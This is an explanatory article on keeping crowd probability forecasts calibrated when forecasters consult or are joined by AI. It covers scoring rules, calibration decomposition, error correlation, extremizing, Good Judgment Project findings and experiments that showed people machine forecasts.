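# Keeping crowd forecasts calibrated when forecasters use AI

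## How calibration and shared error are measured

Crowd forecasting is the practice of asking many people how likely a future event is and combining their answers into a single probability, called the aggregate, which is usually an average or a median. The aggregate tends to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasters because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. People who act on the aggregate also need it to be calibrated, which means that events given a probability of 80%, for example, happen about 80% of the time.

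Language models can now produce probability forecasts too. People consult them before forecasting, tournaments admit them as entrants, and some researchers have replaced the human crowd with a crowd of models. Whether the aggregate forecast stays calibrated then depends partly on how much the forecasters share the same errors. Detecting shared errors requires comparing forecasters with one another. Calibration and shared error both have exact definitions and take little arithmetic to calculate.

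### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting question is a dated claim about the future. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. One was whether Haley Stevens would announce a run for the US Senate in Michigan before May 1, 2025 (yes), and another was whether Discord would announce plans for a stock market listing before July 1, 2025 (no). A question resolves when its outcome becomes known, and forecasts can't be scored until then.

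Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the usual score while working at the US Weather Bureau. Write the outcome $y$ as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome, averaged over $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. The modern version for yes-or-no questions is half of that.)

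Brier worried that forecasters would shade their numbers to suit the scoring rule. This can easily happen. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. The Brier score does not reward such exaggeration. If the true probability is $p^*$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is $(q-p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at $q = p^*$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

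Some tournaments, including those on Metaculus, instead use the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident misses far more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. Under the Brier score, the same move adds less than 0.02 to the penalty for a miss. Miscalibration near 0% and 100% therefore matters much more in a log-scored tournament, and Aitchison and colleagues keep all their combined forecasts between 5% and 95% for this reason. Metaculus rescales the log score in two ways. Its Baseline score gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. Its Peer score is the average gap between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so it depends on who else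 took part.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their true probabilities only if their reward rises in proportion to their score. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls leading a football forecasting tournament at the University of York with a few games left, and submitting more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones solely to protect the lead. The runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds throughout.

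### Calibration error, discrimination and outcome variance

Two forecasters can get the same Brier score for quite different reasons. To separate the reasons, put all the forecasts of 10% in one group, all the forecasts of 20% in another, and so on. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ forecasts of probability $q_k$, and let $f_k$ be the share of those events that happened. Let $f$ be the share of all $N$ events that happened. Then

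$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - f)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into calibration error, discrimination and outcome variance. Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Statisticians call it "resolution", which can be confused with the resolution of a question. Outcome variance depends only on the questions.

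If six of ten events forecast at 80% happen, the calibration error is $(0.8-0.6)^2 = 0.04$. All ten forecasts are in one group, so discrimination is zero, and the outcome variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The Brier score is therefore $0.04 - 0 + 0.24 = 0.28$.

Ten events is a very small sample, though, and small samples make everyone look somewhat miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% ten times will see six or fewer of the events happen about 12% of the time, and their measured calibration error will average 0.016 by luck alone.

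Good calibration is also cheap. Imagine 100 questions, half of which resolve yes, and three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% to half and 10% to half; 90% and 10% of them happen | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Says 90% to half and 10% to half; 70% and 30% of them happen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

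The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The overconfident forecaster in the last row does separate them, yet gets the same score. Replacing each 90% with 70% and each 10% with 30% lowers the overconfident forecaster's score to 0.21. Adjusting forecasts by a rule fitted to earlier, resolved questions is called recalibration. It can remove calibration error, but it cannot add discrimination that the forecasts lack.

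This also happens with real forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, split the Brier scores of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into their components. The European weather centre's system, which combines 52 runs of a weather model, discriminated better than a reference forecast based on past climate (0.044 against 0.032), but its Brier score was worse (0.266 against 0.234) because its calibration error was three times as large. A statistically corrected version cut the calibration error from 0.066 to 0.018 and scored 0.232, although it lost some discrimination.

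Published calibration figures depend heavily on how analysts group the forecasts, which matters when comparing them. Forecasters rarely stick to round numbers, so analysts have to sort the probabilities into bins, and Murphy's split is then no longer exact. For one set of 86 forecasts at Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different calibration plots from 9, 10 and 11 bins. To address this, they let an algorithm choose the bins, requiring only that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises, but most tournament reports use a cruder method.

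Raw Brier scores are hard to compare between tournaments either. Always forecasting the base rate takes no skill, but it scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. A score of 0.10 can therefore be excellent on one set of questions and worse than forecasting the base rate on another. MacKay concludes that scores on different sets of events cannot be compared fairly.

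### Why an average beats its average member

So far the forecaster could be one person or a whole crowd. What a crowd adds comes from an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, introduced for combinations of neural networks. For $n$ forecasts $p_i$ with mean $\bar p$, on a single question with outcome $y$,

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

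The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. This follows from writing each member's error, $p_i - y$, as $(p_i - \bar p) + (\bar p - y)$, squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

Suppose two people forecast 0.6 and 0.9 for an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Each forecast is 0.15 from the mean of 0.75, so the spread (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.0225. The averaged forecast's squared error is $0.085 - 0.0225 = 0.0625$, which equals $(1-0.75)^2$. This is lower than the two people's average squared error, but much higher than that of the person who said 0.9.

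*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the identity to other scores, each with its own way of averaging. For the log score, the average is the mean of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

The identity does not show that a more varied crowd will be more accurate, because a change that widens the spread also changes the members' individual errors. If the 0.6 forecast were 0.3, the spread would quadruple to 0.09, but the members' mean squared error would rise to 0.25 and the squared error of their average would rise from 0.0625 to 0.16. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, tested this on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs, and found that wider spread went with larger collective error, presumably because forecasters disagreed more in quarters that were hard to predict. Douven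 (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, calls a crowd diverse when its members' errors correlate weakly, however widely their forecasts are spread.

### How many independent forecasters a crowd is worth

Suppose each of $n$ forecasters departs from the best available forecast by some random amount with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the departures of any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is then $\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$, a classical result that *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) applies to teams of AI models. Adding forecasters shrinks the second term and does nothing to the first. A crowd of $m$ fully independent forecasters would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

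$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten forecasters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones at $\rho = 0.2$ and about 1.2 at $\rho = 0.8$. Adding ninety more raises these numbers only to about 4.8 and 1.25. $m$ never exceeds $1/\rho$, however large the crowd.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, first worked out how quickly dependence reduces the value of extra sources, and remarked on how low the limits on that value are. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, still called the result surprising. The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, all pairs correlate equally and nobody is biased. No real crowd meets these assumptions, so $m$ is best treated as a rough guide.

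The formula uses the correlation between forecasters' deviations from the best available forecast, because their raw errors, $p - y$, also contain the luck of the outcome, which every forecaster shares. Suppose the best possible forecast is 70% on many questions, and two people's forecasts scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their noise has zero correlation, but their raw errors have a correlation of about 0.95, because both miss by a lot whenever the event fails to happen. With 0.95 in the formula, the second person appears to add almost nothing, even though averaging the two forecasts halves the only part of the error that anyone could have removed. A high correlation between raw errors, like the 0.77 between language models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), therefore does not translate directly into an effective number.

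Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, attribute forecasting error to noise, bias (a systematic lean in one direction) and lack of information. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, they applied this model to geopolitical forecasting tournaments and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole crowd shares.

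Experts' judgments correlate mostly because experts look at the same information. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu collect correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling between experts' judgments (not their errors). In their mathematical model, agreement rises when the available clues overlap and when judges weigh the clues alike. Agreement falls when judges are erratic, so a low correlation is not always a good sign.

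Shared information affects the calibration of an average forecast. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. If the pieces are independent, someone who had both would say about 84%, so the average of 70% is too close to 50%. Forecasters correct such averages by extremizing, which means moving them away from 50%. If the two people read the same article, 70% is already right and extremizing makes the aggregate overconfident. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so the right correction depends on where the forecasters got their evidence, and AI changes that.

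### Adviser, crowd member, replacement

When an AI adviser gives people its forecast or reasoning before they settle on their own forecasts, each person may improve while the crowd gets worse. Suppose ten people and an AI make forecasts with independent, equally large noise. If everyone moves halfway to the AI's forecast, each person's noise variance falls by half, but the variance of the crowd's average rises to 2.75 times what it was, because all ten forecasts now share the AI's error. When everyone moves halfway, the crowd improves only if the AI's noise variance is below 30% of a person's. For calibration, the question is whether a correction fitted to the crowd's forecasts before it had advice still works afterwards.

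An AI that joins as a crowd member submits its own forecast, which the aggregate counts alongside the human ones. Even a mediocre AI can improve the aggregate if its errors differ from everyone else's. According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Abels and Lenaerts found in 2025 that language models were individually more accurate, people were more diverse, and mixed groups beat groups of only models or only people. But someone can easily enter the same model twenty times under different names, and those entries then need to be weighted so that one reading of the evidence does not count as twenty.

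A crowd made up only of models is cheap and fast, and Douven considers it as a substitute for human panels. Averaging does not remove bias the models share, so the first thing to check is whether events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Recalibration could in principle correct a stable bias, but it requires resolved questions, and the answers to old questions may be in a model's training data. A rule fitted to those questions would reflect the model's recall and could be badly wrong for its forecasts.

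## The Good Judgment Project: correcting a human crowd

The best-known experiments on improving a crowd's forecasts ran from 2011 to 2015, before language models could make useful forecasts. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a forecasting tournament after a National Academy of Sciences report called for systematically tracking the accuracy of intelligence analysts' forecasts (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). Five university groups recruited volunteers, asked them for probabilities of world events and competed to submit the most accurate aggregate. Satopää and colleagues count more than 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts over the four years.

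The Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led at the University of Pennsylvania, won the first two years of IARPA's forecasting tournament. IARPA then stopped funding the other groups, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork, so its results are unusually good evidence of what makes forecasters more accurate.

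### Training and teamwork

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their forecasts whenever they liked. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, but leaderboards showed who was doing best.

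The first year's 1,593 forecasters received training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. The probability course took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average existing estimates such as polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence. The project also varied how much contact forecasters had with each other. Some worked alone, others worked alone but saw the distribution of everyone's forecasts, and the rest worked in teams of up to 25 who exchanged news and arguments on a website.

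In its second year, the project kept probability training and teams, and added elite teams of superforecasters. The table shows individual forecasters' average Brier scores that year on questions open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, so the scores in the table are half of theirs.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
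| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In a team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, trained people working alone scored 8% better than untrained people working alone, and untrained people in teams scored 18% better. Training and teamwork together improved scores by 28%. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis research finds* gives a smaller overall figure for teams, about 10%. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so raw averages like these can mislead. When Mellers and colleagues standardized the scores within each question, both training and teamwork still helped in both years.

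On a single question, the trained teams could easily do worse than untrained people working alone. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and gradually lowered their forecasts as the months passed. Then, on December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on this question and the untrained people working alone scored about 0.66, where lower is better.

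The people who worked alone but saw everyone else's forecasts are the closest human parallel to people with an AI adviser. They were more accurate than people who worked alone without seeing others' forecasts, and less accurate than those in teams. Mellers and colleagues recognized the danger of herding when they designed this condition, but comparing individual scores cannot rule it out, because individuals can improve by copying the crowd's median without improving the median itself.

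Individual forecasters were well calibrated but tended to be overconfident. Moore, Swift and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points overall, and by 1 point if they had both training and a team. The worst errors were in the most extreme forecasts. In the 2014 data, forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of a question's life, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. Many people had apparently declared certainty early and never revised their forecasts.

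### What superforecaster teams added

At the end of the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, into five teams of twelve. Their scores did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year's scores had been mostly luck. In the middle weeks, their Brier scores were about a third lower than those of trained people on ordinary teams, and both their calibration and their discrimination were better.

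Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of regular teams, and answering 95 questions each instead of 61. They were more likely to share news and to question their teammates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

Nobody assigned people to these teams at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from talent and how much from working with other talented people. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created. The superforecasters' record has since become the usual human standard for AI forecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, disputes claims that AI has already matched it.

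### How much of the gain was less noise

In 2021 Satopää and colleagues went back to the project's data to find out how training, teamwork and selection had changed people's forecasts. They used their bias, information and noise (BIN) model, which they illustrate with a game where a forecaster gives the probability that a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses.

If a fair coin is tossed twice and forecasters have no information, the right forecast for two heads is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is information because it correlates with the outcome. A forecaster who sees neither toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% instead of 25%, which is bias. A forecaster who watches an unrelated coin by mistake also says 50% half the time and 0% the other half, but this variation is noise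 because it doesn't correlate with the outcome.

To apply this to real events, the model adds up everything that bears on an event into a hidden variable $Z^*$, with variance 1, and the event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading $Z$ of that variable. Then

$$\text{bias} = E[Z]-E[Z^*], \qquad \text{information} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*), \qquad \text{noise} = \mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*)$$

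The forecaster doesn't know about the bias or the noise and treats the whole reading as signal. Noise therefore moves forecasts too far from the base rate, which looks like overconfidence on a calibration plot. The BIN model classes this overconfidence as noise and uses "bias" only for probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Most groups in the tournament were biased in this sense, because they overestimated how often the status quo would change, which it did on about 19% of the questions.

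Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The table gives each improvement as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Training people in teams | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
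| Putting trained people in teams | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Noise reduction accounts for more than 80% of the benefit of training and roughly half the benefit of teams and of superforecasters. This is surprising because the project designed the training to remove biases such as ignoring base rates. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training mostly taught people to translate vague hunches into numbers consistently. They concede that "noise" might include some systematic effects missing from the model, although tests on simulated data make this less likely.

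These percentages describe individuals. A crowd would probably gain less, because averaging already removes much of the noise. Extra information is more valuable to a crowd, because averaging cannot create it. On the model's information scale, where 1 means knowing the outcome, superforecasters scored 0.60 and members of ordinary trained teams scored 0.44.

About ten days before questions resolved, the superforecasters became more biased than the regular teams because they pushed unlikely events too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suggest that some were trying to finish first. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% slightly improves the score on nearly every such question, and a forecaster who wants first place may accept a very bad score on the rare one where the event happens. Elite forecasters' probabilities can therefore need to be made less extreme, which is the opposite of the correction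 for a timid crowd.

### Why averages come out too timid

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, provided that each forecast has nonzero weight.

In the coin game, averaging two perfectly calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. Suppose Ann sees only the first toss, Bob sees only the second, and both forecast the chance of two heads. Each is perfectly calibrated, saying 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails. Their average is 50% only when both have seen heads, so the event is certain. When the average is 25%, one of them has seen tails, so the event is impossible.

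A few lines of algebra give the general result for two forecasters. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are calibrated, each forecast's covariance with the outcome $y$ equals its own variance. The covariance of their average $\bar p$ with the outcome is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar p, y) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_1)+\mathrm{Var}(p_2)}{2} = \mathrm{Var}(\bar p) + \frac{1}{4}E\left[(p_1-p_2)^2\right]$$

If the average were calibrated, its covariance with the outcome would equal $\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)$. The last term stands in the way. It is the average spread between the two forecasts, and it is positive unless they always agree. Outcomes therefore vary more with the average than the average's own numbers imply, which means that the average stays too close to the base rate. The best straight-line correction multiplies its distance from the base rate by

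$$1 + \frac{\text{average spread}}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)}$$

Satopää and Ungar (2015) say the fault arises because a weighted average only finds a compromise between the forecasters' numbers and does not collect their information.

Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated, and their overconfidence can offset some of the average's bias toward 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, by Baron and colleagues (2014), still gives good reasons to extremize. One is random error near the ends of the scale. Suppose the right probability is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One person overstates the odds threefold and says 96.4%, and another understates them threefold and says 75%. Their errors are equally large in log-odds, but the average of the two probabilities is only 85.7%. Averaging the log-odds gives 90%, and the median of a large crowd also avoids the problem.

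Baron and colleagues' other reason applies to the mean, the median and the average log-odds. Sensible forecasters stay closer to 50% to allow for what they don't know, even though others in the crowd may know some of it.

A simple formula can correct for this. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, treat each expert's log-odds as the correct log-odds divided by some number $a$, plus random error. The best estimate then comes from averaging the log-odds and multiplying by $a$:

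$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = a \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With $a = 1$ this is a plain average of log-odds, and any larger value extremizes. The formula is hard to overfit because it has only one parameter. It beat several widely used methods on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events, and the best values of $a$ ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9. The project's best aggregate in the tournament used extremizing, gave more weight to better forecasters, and gave less weight to old forecasts.

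The formula moves forecasts away from 50%, but *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving them away from the base rate. Suppose the crowd gives a 30% chance to an event of a kind that happens 19% of the time. The crowd has evidence that this event is more likely than usual, yet extremizing from 50% with $a = 2$ cuts the forecast to 16%. Extremizing from the base rate raises it to 44%. The paper's method made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

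The order of the steps also matters. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) tested recalibration before and after averaging. Among the simpler methods, the best recalibrated each person's forecasts first and then averaged the log-odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of a simple average, and it did better on 86% of the questions.

### Polls against markets

A prediction market is another way to combine forecasts. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the aggregate probability. In a prediction poll, people give probabilities and a formula combines them. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on 261 events over two seasons of the tournament, with more than 2,400 people randomly assigned to markets or polls.

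Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the polls were more accurate than the markets when people forecast in teams and the researchers favored recent forecasts and people with good records, then recalibrated the combined result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* adds that these teams had up to 15 members and that the researchers also weighted people by their behavior.

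This is strong evidence that a crowd's forecasts can contain much more information than their simple average, but weaker evidence for extremizing itself, because the winning method combined teamwork with several statistical steps. The market prices also left out some of what traders knew. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining the prices with traders' stated beliefs gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

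### Two forecasts of 80%

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much of their information forecasters have in common, so an aggregator can easily get it wrong. A crowd of two is enough to calculate the resulting error. Suppose two people start at 50%, look at some evidence and each report 80%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both are perfectly calibrated and always end up at either 80% or 20%.

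A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the two people's evidence is independent given the outcome, someone who had seen all of it would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94.1%. On the log-odds scale, each person's forecast is 1.39 and the correct forecast is 2.77, so the correct extremizing factor is exactly 2.

If both people relied on the same article, the second forecast adds nothing and the right answer is 80%. An aggregator that still doubles the log-odds will report 94.1%, and its expected Brier score will worsen from 0.16 to 0.18. The increase is $(0.941-0.8)^2$, or about 0.02. For comparison, training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.015 in the middle weeks of a question. Failing to extremize when the evidence is independent also worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.02. Under the log score, however, extremizing shared evidence adds a larger penalty (0.115)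 than failing to extremize independent evidence (0.081).

Most crowds fall in between. If the two people share a source on half of all questions, and nobody knows which half, the event happens 85.7% of the time when both say 80%. The best factor is about 1.3. Fitting an aggregator to past questions would give this value without anyone measuring the overlap, and the aggregator would work well as long as people kept getting their information the same way.

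By the same reasoning, $n$ forecasters with fully independent evidence need a factor of $n$, so ten people who each say 60% would justify a forecast of 98%. The factors of 1.2 to 3.9 that fitted the geopolitical questions are far lower than the number of people in those crowds. This suggests that the experts' evidence overlapped heavily, although random error also affects the best factor.

Sharing an AI adviser could quickly change how much forecasters' information overlaps. Suppose a platform has correctly fitted an extremizing factor of 2, and its two forecasters then both start adopting the same language model's answers. If the model is as good as their old sources, each person stays calibrated and still says 80% or 20%. Neither person's record would show a problem, but the aggregate is now overconfident whenever it is 94.1%. Teams of bots that extremize their own averages run the same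 risk if all the bots use one underlying model.

The change does show up when the forecasters are compared over many questions. With independent evidence, the two people give the same number 68% of the time, and with a shared source they always do. In the independent case, the average spread is 0.0288 and the variance of the average is 0.0612, so the straight-line correction above uses a multiplier of 1.47 and moves 80% to 94.1%. With a shared source, the spread is zero, so the multiplier is 1 and the forecast stays at 80%.

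A platform could therefore treat a sudden drop in disagreement as a reason to check its extremizing factor. But disagreement also falls when people become less noisy, as the project's trained forecasters did, and the platform can't tell from the drop alone which has happened. To find the new factor, it needs questions that have resolved since people began using the AI.

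## Two experiments that gave people a machine's forecast

When a platform's forecasters start using AI, the platform usually has no control group, so it can't tell what they would have forecast without AI. Two large experiments had control groups. In 2019, researchers showed some paid forecasters a statistical model's predictions and showed others only the data behind them. In 2023, another team gave each of about a thousand people one of three chatbots. Both teams found that at least some individual forecasters improved, but their evidence about the crowd was much weaker. Neither reported whether the crowd's forecasts were calibrated.

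### SAGE: statistical forecasts for a paid crowd

After the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and automated models could forecast world events better together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, SAGE, and its results from April to November 2019. The experiment had 398 questions on subjects such as exchange rates, flu cases and battle deaths, and 1,085 forecasters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. SAGE's forecasters earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts.

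SAGE gave forecasters a statistical forecast on only 177 of the 398 questions, because the other 221 came with no historical data to extrapolate from. It used ARIMA, a standard method that predicts a series from its recent values and forecast errors, and converted the prediction into a probability for each possible answer. The competition's rules barred the team from tuning models by hand, and new data sources sometimes arrived a couple of hours before the questions opened.

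SAGE randomly assigned its 547 forecasters to three groups. The first saw historical charts, the second also saw the ARIMA forecast, and the third could also change the model's settings. A separate team ran a control group of 538 people on a different website with no charts or machine forecasts. The table shows individual Brier scores, standardized within each question so that 0 is average and lower is better.

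| What people saw | People | Mean | Median | Cutoff for best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chart or machine forecast | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Chart | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Chart and machine forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Chart and adjustable machine forecast | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Adding the machine forecast to the chart improved the mean score by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Better forecasters gained more. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the machine's forecast scored −0.618, against −0.545 in the control group. The adjustable version added little because people rarely changed the settings. The control group had a better mean score than all three SAGE groups, but it also used a different website, so this doesn't show that charts are harmful.

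SAGE computed its aggregate from the most recent 40% of people's forecasts on each question, giving more weight to people with good records, people who updated often in small steps, and people who wrote longer explanations. It then added the machine's forecast, which counted as much as eight average people on questions with a data series and as much as four on the rest. SAGE's best official entry had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, about 10% lower than the 0.3398 of the control platform's best entry.

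SAGE's best entry combined the control group's forecasts with its own, so it drew on about twice as many people and was not a clean test of machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues reran the season to find the source of the advantage. Applying SAGE's formula to the control group's forecasts alone produced about 31% of it. Adding SAGE's own forecasters, 357 of whom could see machine forecasts, brought the total to 97%. Putting the machine's forecasts directly into the formula supplied the remaining 3%.

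A more direct comparison covers the questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available. On those questions, the aggregate from people who could see machine forecasts scored 6% better than that of people who could not. Adding the machine's forecast to the formula improved the score by another 2% to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

The best formula extremized less than its rivals. It made the aggregate less extreme early in the season and only slightly more extreme by the end. It also improved the aggregate of the control group, who had never seen a machine forecast. So although people who share a source need less extremizing, the shared machine forecasts may not be why the formula worked better.

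The strongest reason to include the machine's forecasts in the crowd was that their errors differed from people's. On 153 questions, a simple average of ARIMA and another statistical method beat the average person and came slightly behind the best aggregate of people who hadn't seen a machine forecast. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.3, even though the same surprises affected both. But the team couldn't easily tell in advance which would do better. An algorithm it trained to pick the questions where the machine would do better scored 0.60 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1.

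Benjamin and colleagues also deleted randomly chosen people from the data, and the aggregates that included machine forecasts lost less accuracy than those without them. The researchers conclude that the main benefit of a hybrid system is that the same number of people can cover more questions.

### How far people moved toward the machine

In an earlier SAGE season, in 2018, showing people the same machine forecast made their own forecasts less diverse. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, randomly assigned unpaid volunteers to see historical charts either with or without an ARIMA forecast. The average variance between people's forecasts was 29% lower with the machine's forecast (0.052) than without it (0.073).

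For one question, people predicted the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on June 29, 2018. At first, the two groups' forecasts were similar. As the date approached, people without the machine's forecast moved toward the right answer, while people who could see it stayed closer to the machine's forecast. Asking more people from the second group would not have corrected the error, because they all leaned toward the same forecast.

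SAGE did not use independent-first elicitation, a safeguard that records people's forecasts before showing them the machine's, so Abeliuk and colleagues estimated those first opinions from the other group. They assumed each person's final forecast was a weighted average of their own opinion and the machine's forecast. The best fit gave the machine's forecast a weight of about 14%. This matches the lower variance, since shrinking everyone's distance from the machine's forecast by 14% multiplies the variance by $0.86^2 = 0.74$.

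Whether a weight of 14% helps the crowd depends on how noisy the machine is and how good the crowd already was. Let $V$ be the noise variance of the crowd's own average, $v$ the machine's noise variance, and $w$ the weight that everyone gives the machine. If the two sources of noise are independent, the variance of the new average is

$$(1-w)^2 V + w^2 v$$

This is lower than $V$ when

$$\frac{v}{V} < \frac{2-w}{w}$$

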